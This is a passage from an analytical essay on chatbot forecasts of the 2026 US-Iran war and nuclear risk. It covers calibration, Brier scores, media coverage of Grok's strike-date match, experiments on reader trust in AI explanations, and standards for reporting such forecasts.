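The result also depends on what counts as a pause. Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* says the ceasefire and the June agreement halted large-scale fighting. Task & Purpose's *Tracking America’s latest conflict* calls the truce a "ceasefire in name only" and says the fighting never really stopped. ABP Live's *US-Iran War* reports that even in November, Trump called the war "effectively over" in a military sense, while the former American ambassador Ian Kelly saw only a "virtual ceasefire".

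The same ambiguity affects the predictions that Opper published in late March. Sonar Pro chose one month, and a ceasefire followed about two weeks later. GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Kimi chose more than a year, and in November, nearly nine months into the war, there was still no settlement. Both predictions could end up looking right. GPT-5.4 expected de-escalation within weeks in one exercise and a war of more than a year in the other, without necessarily contradicting itself. Seeing only one of these answers would have made it look either optimistic or pessimistic.

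### A scenario that can't lose

In June 2025, during the earlier Twelve-Day War between Israel and Iran, the news site Decrypt asked seven chatbots how the conflict would go. Six predicted a long shadow war, which usually means sabotage, cyberattacks and fighting through allied militias instead of open battle. The seventh predicted a quick settlement.

A ceasefire took hold on the twelfth day of the war. The next day, AP's *Trump says US and Iranian officials will talk next week* (2025) reported that it appeared to be holding and quoted Trump as saying "the war is done". At that point the lone chatbot's forecast seemed more accurate than those of the other six. Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the other six forecasts seemed to be a better guide to the conflict.

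Both claims are weak. The ceasefire did not settle the dispute, since Iran still insisted on its nuclear programme and its parliament was moving to stop cooperating with the UN's inspectors. A shadow war is an alternative to open war, so an air campaign that killed Iran's Supreme Leader is weak evidence for one. Yet a supporter of the six could count the ceasefire as a lull in the shadow war and the attack as its climax, and a supporter of the one could treat the 2026 war as a separate event. Because the majority's scenario had no deadline and no definition, almost any outcome short of complete peace would have fitted it.

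Two precise questions would have separated the possibilities: whether Israel or Iran would bomb the other's territory between 1 July and 31 December 2025, and whether Iran would sign an agreement on its nuclear programme by the end of that year. The answer to both was no, so a chatbot that gave either event a high probability would have lost points, whatever scenario it described.

### Measuring a lean

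A forecaster that leans towards war gives acts of war higher probabilities, on average, than the rate at which they happen. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 200 questions about whether a strike will take place by a certain date. Its answers average 25%, but only 30 strikes happen, or 15%, so it has overestimated strikes by ten percentage points. The chatbot should also answer similar questions about ceasefires and agreements before this is called a lean towards war. If it overestimates those by ten points as well, it expects too much change of every kind.

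The 42 questions from the Iran war are too few to show whether chatbots lean towards war or peace, and the models' worst errors were not all in the same direction. Their average estimate of the chance that diplomacy would take priority over military action was 52% on the day before the strikes, which was too peaceful. They gave an 82% chance that Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments, which was too warlike. They apparently gave about a 62% chance that American ground forces would be used. That had not happened by mid-March, when the researchers finished their paper, though it could still have happened later.

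These examples don't suggest that the models simply expected things to stay as they were, though in many crises that would have been a good strategy. The Business Times' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026) reported that on 2 November 2026 oil prices fell 7% on hopes of a deal between Washington and Tehran, while Iranian sources thought a new American attack more likely than a deal. Two weeks later there had been neither a deal nor an attack. A forecaster who usually predicts no change is biased only if change happens more often than the forecasts imply.

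Payne's games include several failures of this kind. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real nuclear strike, but still predicted only another threat. In another game, Claude was close to winning but read GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness, and lost on that turn. Payne selected these cases because they were dramatic, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

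**Rare events.** The five models' estimates for nuclear use in the Iran war average 9%. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although nuclear-armed states have fought many wars. If they have fought 30 (a rough figure for illustration), a standard rule for events that have never happened in *n* trials puts the chance of nuclear use in the next war at 1/(*n* + 2), or about 3%. Claude gave the same figure, while Gemini's and Qwen's 15% looks high. But special circumstances could justify a higher estimate, and one war without nuclear use can't show that 15% was wrong.

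Ordinary accuracy scores would hardly reveal such an error. If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the second part depends on the forecast. If the true chance is 1% and the forecast is 9%, that part is 0.08², or 0.0064. A chatbot could therefore overstate the chance of every remote catastrophe ninefold and still do well on a leaderboard.

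One possible cause is the pull towards 50% that Zhu and Griffiths proposed. With the earlier formula, 0.8*p* + 10%, a belief of 1% becomes 10.8% and one of 95% becomes 86%. A chatbot with this bias would overstate the danger of war in quiet times and understate it when war was close. Someone who tested it only in quiet times would conclude that it leans towards war.

EvolveCast, a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, tested how models revise their forecasts when they get new evidence. According to a summary by Li and colleagues, the revisions were typically too cautious, and also inconsistent. Suppose a chatbot gives a strike a 30% chance, and then an embassy evacuates its staff, which is three times as likely if a strike is coming as if it isn't. The odds should triple from 3:7 to 9:7, a 56% chance, so a chatbot that moves only to 40% has been too cautious. Cho and Koshiyama also found inconsistent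 revisions, with stronger evidence sometimes moving a model's estimate the wrong way.

A chatbot that updates slowly stays close to its earlier estimates. As a crisis builds, its estimate of the chance of war will lag behind the danger, and once the fighting starts, its forecasts may be just as slow to reflect an approaching ceasefire. GPT-5.4's forecasts during the first week of the Iran war could be an example. It first forecast that the conflict would start to ease within one to four weeks. The forecast was one to three weeks after the war had spread to the Gulf's energy plants, and two to four weeks on 6 March. It hardly changed while the war grew much larger. But the ceasefire came only five days after the last of these windows ended, so a bigger revision could easily have made the forecast worse.

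## What happens when chatbot forecasts are published as analysis?

Within minutes of the first strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, people on X were claiming that Grok had predicted the date. They meant the exercise in which The Jerusalem Post pressed four chatbots to name a day and Grok named 28 February. Elon Musk, who owns X and whose company makes Grok, wrote the same day that "Prediction of the future is the best measure of intelligence," as quoted in LatestLY's *Elon Musk Reacts As Grok AI Predicted February 28* (2026).

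Grok's answer had been more careful than that. It included a condition about the Geneva talks and, in the second run, a caveat that the forecast was uncertain. Grok got the date right, but it had predicted a limited American strike, and the actual attack was a joint American-Israeli operation that killed Iran's Supreme Leader.

Much of this disappeared as the story spread. Hindustan Times' *Did Grok forecast exact date of US-Israel attacks on Iran?* left out the Geneva condition and the other chatbots' dates, and repeated users' claim that Grok had predicted the strikes "well in advance", though it had done so three days before. Mint's *Did Grok predict US attack on Iran?* (2026) mentioned Geneva and covered all four chatbots, but still said Grok had "accurately predicted the date". The Slovak site Interez reproduced a post by the X account X Freeze, which insisted "This wasn't a lucky guess"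 and credited Grok with analysing the outcomes of the Geneva talks. Grok couldn't have known how that Thursday's talks would end, because the Post published Grok's answer the day before.

Grok's forecast applied only if the talks failed. If they had produced a deal and no strike had followed, the forecast would have been void rather than wrong. Even now it's debatable whether the talks failed, since the Omani mediators had reported significant progress.

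The Jerusalem Post wrote of Grok in a follow-up article, "It guessed, and the guess matched." The article cited a Reuters report in which an Israeli defence official said that planners had set the launch date weeks in advance. The chatbots had no access to that plan. If anything, the public evidence pointed to a later date, because an American official had told Reuters that some US forces would not be in place until mid-March. One correct date can't show whether Grok had good grounds for discounting this evidence or failed to take it into account.

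### Eight days out of eleven

The four chatbots' answers covered most of the days on which people were expecting an attack.

| Date | Named by |
|---|---|
| 26 and 27 February | Nobody |
| 28 February | Grok, twice |
| 1 March | ChatGPT, first answer |
| 2 March | Nobody |
| 3 March | ChatGPT, second answer |
| 4 to 6 March | Gemini |
| 7 and 8 March | Claude |

The chatbots' dates covered 8 of the 11 days from 26 February to 8 March. If the attack was certain to fall within that period and each day was equally likely, the chance that at least one chatbot would match was 8/11, or 73%. If the attack had come on 5 March, for example, the headlines could have been about Gemini. ChatGPT also gave a period of danger up to 6 March, and counting it would add 2 March and raise the chance to 82%.

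The 73% applies only if there was an attack in that period, which was far from certain. The Polymarket prices of 21 February, discussed earlier, imply a chance of about 2.5% for each remaining day of February and 1.4% for each day of March. On those figures, the chance of an attack was about 12% for the eight named days together and 2.5% for Grok's day. A match by one of the four chatbots was therefore about five times as likely as a match by Grok in particular, but still mildly surprising. All four deserve a little credit for expecting an attack soon, although the newspaper's question strongly suggested that answer.

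Judging Grok by Musk's measure of intelligence would require a longer record of forecasts. If Grok had a 2.5% chance of naming the right day by luck in each of ten such exercises, it would get at least two right by luck only about 2.5% of the time. ForecastBench already provides better evidence of xAI's forecasting ability. One of the company's systems came close to the superforecasters there over many questions.

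### "Up to 15%"

Few published chatbot forecasts attract as much attention as Grok's. In a more routine example, Krechmarovskaya (2026) asked four chatbots for the probability of nuclear war in 2026 and where it might start. Her article for the Ukrainian news site Comments.ua begins with the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight.

| Chatbot | Full-scale nuclear war | Other figure given |
|---|---|---|
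| ChatGPT | About 1% | 4–6% for any use of nuclear weapons |
| Gemini | 5–7% | About 12% for an accidental launch or a tactical weapon in a local conflict |
| DeepSeek | 10–15% | None |
| Grok | 3–5% | None |

The article leads with ChatGPT's 4–6%, so a reader who skims the first figure for each chatbot will think that ChatGPT roughly agrees with Gemini and Grok, even though its estimate for full-scale war is the lowest by a wide margin. Krechmarovskaya concludes that the chatbots put the probability of full-scale nuclear war at "up to 15%", the top of the highest range. The midpoints for full-scale war average about 6%, but averaging hides the main result, that DeepSeek's estimate is more than ten times ChatGPT's.

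Simple arithmetic shows that DeepSeek's figure needs explaining. If the chance of full-scale nuclear war were 12.5% every year, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would be 0.875¹⁰, or 26%. Over the roughly 75 years in which at least two countries have had nuclear weapons, it would be about 1 in 22,000. DeepSeek may have considered 2026 far more dangerous than an average year, but then the article should have said why. The reasons it does report, such as the war in Ukraine and tension between India and Pakistan, have mostly existed for years.

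If 2026 passes without a nuclear war, that won't show which chatbot was right either. ChatGPT put the chance of war at 1% and DeepSeek put it at 12.5%, so a year without one would favour ChatGPT's estimate by a factor of only 0.99/0.875, or 1.13.

A similar article on the Russian-language Latvian site BB.lv contains no probabilities. ChatGPT called a full-scale war between Russia and European countries extremely unlikely in the next few years, and Claude estimated that any full-scale invasion would come no earlier than 2030. Both named the Baltic states among the places most at risk, and Claude listed 21 countries that would be relatively safe. Without probabilities, nobody can score these forecasts unless a major war breaks out.

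### How readers react

Chatbots usually give far more space to their reasons than to their percentages, and length by itself makes people more trusting. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a model's answers to quiz and exam questions and asked how likely each was to be right. One part of the experiment varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, people would have rated a right answer above a wrong one about 54% of the time. With only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", the figure was 57%, which is not reliably different. The models' own internal probabilities would have ranked the right answer higher about 75% of the time or more.

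Readers of forecasts also seem to mistake length for quality. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasons that people had submitted in IARPA's geopolitical tournament, some of which other people had rated for quality. The ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count) but only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. When a language model scored the text for sixty features, such as the use of base rates, the combined score had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy. Human readers don't always do this badly, since in a second set of forecasts they judged individual forecasts about as well as the software did. People wrote all the reasons in the tournament, and nobody knows whether the results would be the same for a chatbot's prose.

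Explanations also make people follow a prediction more often. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to guess whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation. Those who saw explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their guesses were no more accurate overall.

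Other experiments suggest that good explanations can help. In one part of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They got 72.5% right with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with only its predictions. But people can check an explanation of a logic question against the question itself, whereas they have to wait for the outcome to check a war forecast. Even with the explanations, people in the experiment failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

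Adding a probability to the prediction didn't help people in the same experiment, who got 47.0% right. This result is directly relevant to news articles that give little more than a percentage, but it isn't conclusive, because Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that information about uncertainty did improve decisions.

Showing people arguments on both sides looks more promising. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had people judge a model's answers to hard science problems, half of which were wrong. People who saw arguments for and against each answer judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, while those who saw only the answer judged 53.8% correctly. Palod and colleagues also claim that one-sided explanations increase false trust, meaning the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their own results,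 false trust was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation. With 25 people per group and eight problems each, most of these differences could be due to chance.

### Learning whom to trust

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they find out it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people reasoning questions and had them discuss five of their answers with a chatbot. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

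Newspaper readers usually get little feedback on whether a chatbot's forecast was right. An article about the odds of war in 2026 can't include the outcome, and by the end of the year few readers will remember which chatbot gave which figure. The feedback they do get is selective, because newspapers run headlines about Grok predicting the date but not about Claude being a week out.

Jones and colleagues also found that people trusted advice from chatbots 83% of the time and advice from other participants, who were not experts, 65% of the time. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) tested predictions about people's own behaviour. Some participants treated an AI's prediction as authoritative without evidence that it could predict anything, but predictions from a human expert had a stronger effect. Readers of an article that quotes a chatbot alongside a retired general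 might therefore trust the general more, though the general's forecasting record may be just as unknown.

### Do people forecast better with a chatbot's help?

The best evidence that chatbot forecasts influence people's own forecasts comes from *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and Park, 2024), which gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. One version of the assistant gave advice modelled on superforecasters' methods, while another was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates. Both groups' forecasts were 24% to 28% more accurate than those of a control group, which had a weaker model that gave no specific forecasting advice. When one question with extreme results was excluded, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

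Surprisingly, even the bad assistant helped. People may have taken useful facts from it and ignored its exaggerated figures, or the conversation may have made them think harder. Either way, the benefit may not extend to newspaper readers, who can't ask the chatbot what it left out. Six questions are also very few, and if several had similar answers, an assistant could have helped with all of them by being right about one thing.

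### How many people get news this way?

According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people in its international survey use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, but only 1% call them their main source. Use ranges from 17% in the youngest group to 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette (2026) reports that use isn't rising in Britain or the United States. About news from chatbots, 20% of the public say they trust it, compared with 44% of the people who use them.

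The low click-through rate mentioned earlier, 4% of all respondents, looks less alarming as a share of users. In the countries surveyed on this point, 9% of people use chatbots for news. If everyone who clicks is among that 9%, they make up about 44% of users (4/9).

More people probably see chatbots' forecasts than these figures suggest, because people who never use a chatbot can still read about Grok's forecasts in a newspaper. Asking for follow-up information was the most common use of chatbots for news, at 42% of users. A user who reads about an air strike and then asks "What happens next?" is asking for a forecast, even if she doesn't think of it as one.

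### Which harms have actually happened?

There is some evidence that published chatbot forecasts gain false authority. News sites presented Grok's match as a successful prediction, and the experiments above show that people follow AI advice too readily. Nobody seems to have measured whether readers of such articles change their minds about a war or act on what they read, for example by cancelling a trip or selling shares.

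Apparent consensus is documented on the chatbots' side, since different models make many of the same errors. BB.lv writes that Claude largely agreed with its "colleague" ChatGPT about Europe. But both chatbots relied on officials' statements about when Russia might be ready for a confrontation with NATO, so the agreement adds little. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average is worth only

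n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. With the correlation of 0.53 found earlier between a Claude model and a Qwen model, four chatbots are worth about 1.5 independent forecasters. It's a conjecture that readers overlook this, but a plausible one, because an article that lists four brand names looks like a survey of four experts.

The harm from alarming forecasts is also conjecture. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes the newspaper's exercise in its public catalogue of AI incidents. The entry, *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, classes the exercise as a "hazard", meaning that harm was plausible but had not occurred. A language model wrote the entry, which wrongly implies that several chatbots at first refused to name a date, when only Claude did. False reassurance could do as much damage as alarm. A family that moved to one of Claude's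 21 "relatively safe" countries would be relying on a list not supported by any probabilities.

Chatbots' forecasts could also affect betting markets, though this is again conjecture. Traders might read a chatbot's forecast and push up the price, and the chatbot might then find the new price and raise its forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast rises by 0.75 points for each point the price rises, and the price rises by 0.2 points for each point the forecast rises. A mistaken 10-point rise in the price would then grow to 10 / (1 − 0.75 × 0.2), or 11.8 points. If traders followed the chatbot more closely, so that the price rose by 0.8 points instead of 0.2, the error would grow to 25 points. Thinly traded contracts on obscure conflicts are more at risk, because in a busy market other traders could make money by correcting the error.

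Chatbots may also find published chatbot forecasts through web search and repeat them. They already do this with officials' forecasts, as when Perplexity's Sonar Pro repeated the White House's estimate of how long the war would last. They could also pick up Krechmarovskaya's "up to 15%" without DeepSeek's name or the three lower estimates. The figure would then appear to have a second, independent source. Chatbots' repetition of what they find online is well documented, but it is still conjecture that a chatbot's forecast would recirculate in this way.

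### The case for publishing

Newspapers still shouldn't ignore chatbots' forecasts. Many commentators mostly make claims that nobody can score, such as that a region is "sliding towards war". A chatbot will give a percentage, which can be scored, for any question an editor asks, at almost no cost, and will answer the same questions again next week.

The Jerusalem Post's exercise shows the benefit of publishing forecasts in advance. Because the newspaper published all four chatbots' dates before the attack, anyone could later see that three of them had missed. Asking the chatbots after the attack what they would have predicted would have been worthless. If the newspaper had kept the answers private and published only the one that matched, that chatbot would have seemed able to foresee the attack.

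A newspaper could build a track record in this way and then check it statistically, a test few columnists have ever faced. To tell whether events that a chatbot gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time rather than 60%, it would need about 84 such forecasts on unrelated events. With that many, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 84), or 5 percentage points, which is half the gap between 70% and 60%. At two forecasts a week, this would take about ten months, and longer in practice because many of the world's crises are related.

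### What should a report include?

Readers can check a chatbot's forecast only if the article gives the exact question and deadline, the model's version, the date of the answer, and whether the chatbot could search the web. They also need to know how many times the chatbot was asked, how much its answers varied, a base rate for comparison, and eventually the outcome. The three articles discussed here differ considerably in how much of this information they give.

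| | The Jerusalem Post | Krechmarovskaya | BB.lv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question | First prompt only | Paraphrase | Paraphrase |
| Deadline | None | End of 2026 | Varies |
| Model version | Second Grok run only | No | GPT-5 for ChatGPT, none for Claude |
| Search setting | "Deep research" runs only | No | No |
| Number of runs | Roughly | No | No |
| Base rate | No | No | No |
| Outcome | In a follow-up | Not yet due | Not yet due |

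The number of times a chatbot was asked the same question is easy to overlook. If its answers have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points (an invented figure), a single answer will typically be about 8 points from the chatbot's average, while the average of 20 answers will typically be off by less than 2. The ranges in Krechmarovskaya's article, such as 5–7%, don't show how much the answers vary between runs, because each chatbot supplied its own range.

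All of this fits into a few sentences, as in this invented example: "On 3 November we asked the chatbot 20 times, in separate conversations with web search on, whether American aircraft would bomb a target in Iran by 31 December. Its answers ranged from 12% to 35% and averaged 21%. There were strikes in 3 of the previous 10 two-month periods. We will report in January whether a strike took place."

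### The intelligence agencies' rules

American intelligence agencies have had to solve a similar problem, because their readers can't check most of their evidence either. Their rules are in *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in 2015 and last amended in 2022. The directive gives analysts a fixed scale for likelihood, much like the one Sherman Kent failed to get the agencies to adopt.

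| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, ChatGPT and Grok rated full-scale nuclear war as having "almost no chance", while Gemini and DeepSeek rated it "very unlikely". The scale is too coarse for rare disasters because it uses the same phrase for a 6% and a 19% chance of nuclear war.

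ODNI's most useful rule for journalists is to keep likelihood separate from confidence. Likelihood is the chance of the event, and confidence depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can have high confidence in a 15% estimate based on plenty of good data, but low confidence in the same estimate if it is little more than a guess. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. None of the three articles indicates how much evidence supports each chatbot's answer.

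Analysts must also separate facts from assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and name signs that would change their estimate. Grok listed events that could change its date, and the Hindustan Times mentioned that it had. Analysts also have to explain why a judgment has changed. ChatGPT's change of date from 1 March to 3 March would need such an explanation, and a longer research run is only a partial one.

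But the directive has no rule on scoring forecasts once the outcome is known, so a newspaper that published how its chatbots' forecasts turned out would go further than the directive requires. The National Intelligence University also reports that analysts use confidence levels inconsistently because the directive didn't define them. A CIA article describes how the agencies' struggle to express uncertainty in the 1970s led the Defense Intelligence Agency to try percentages in two of its main publications in January 1976.

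Disclosing that an AI produced a forecast is a much weaker safeguard. The Jerusalem Post added an editor's note that AI systems had generated all the dates and that the newspaper was making no prediction. The note was honest, but it didn't help readers decide how much weight to give the date of 28 February. OpenAI was already cautioning users in 2022 against accepting its models' answers uncritically, as Steyvers and colleagues point out. General warnings like this don't help users identify the doubtful answers either, because they apply equally to every answer.

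Steyvers and colleagues tested a more specific remedy, matching the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence, so that people read "I am not sure" when the model's own probability was low. People then became better at judging which of the model's answers were right, although their own answers were no more accurate. Newspapers can't see a model's internal probabilities, but they can ask it the same question 20 times and print how much the answers differ.
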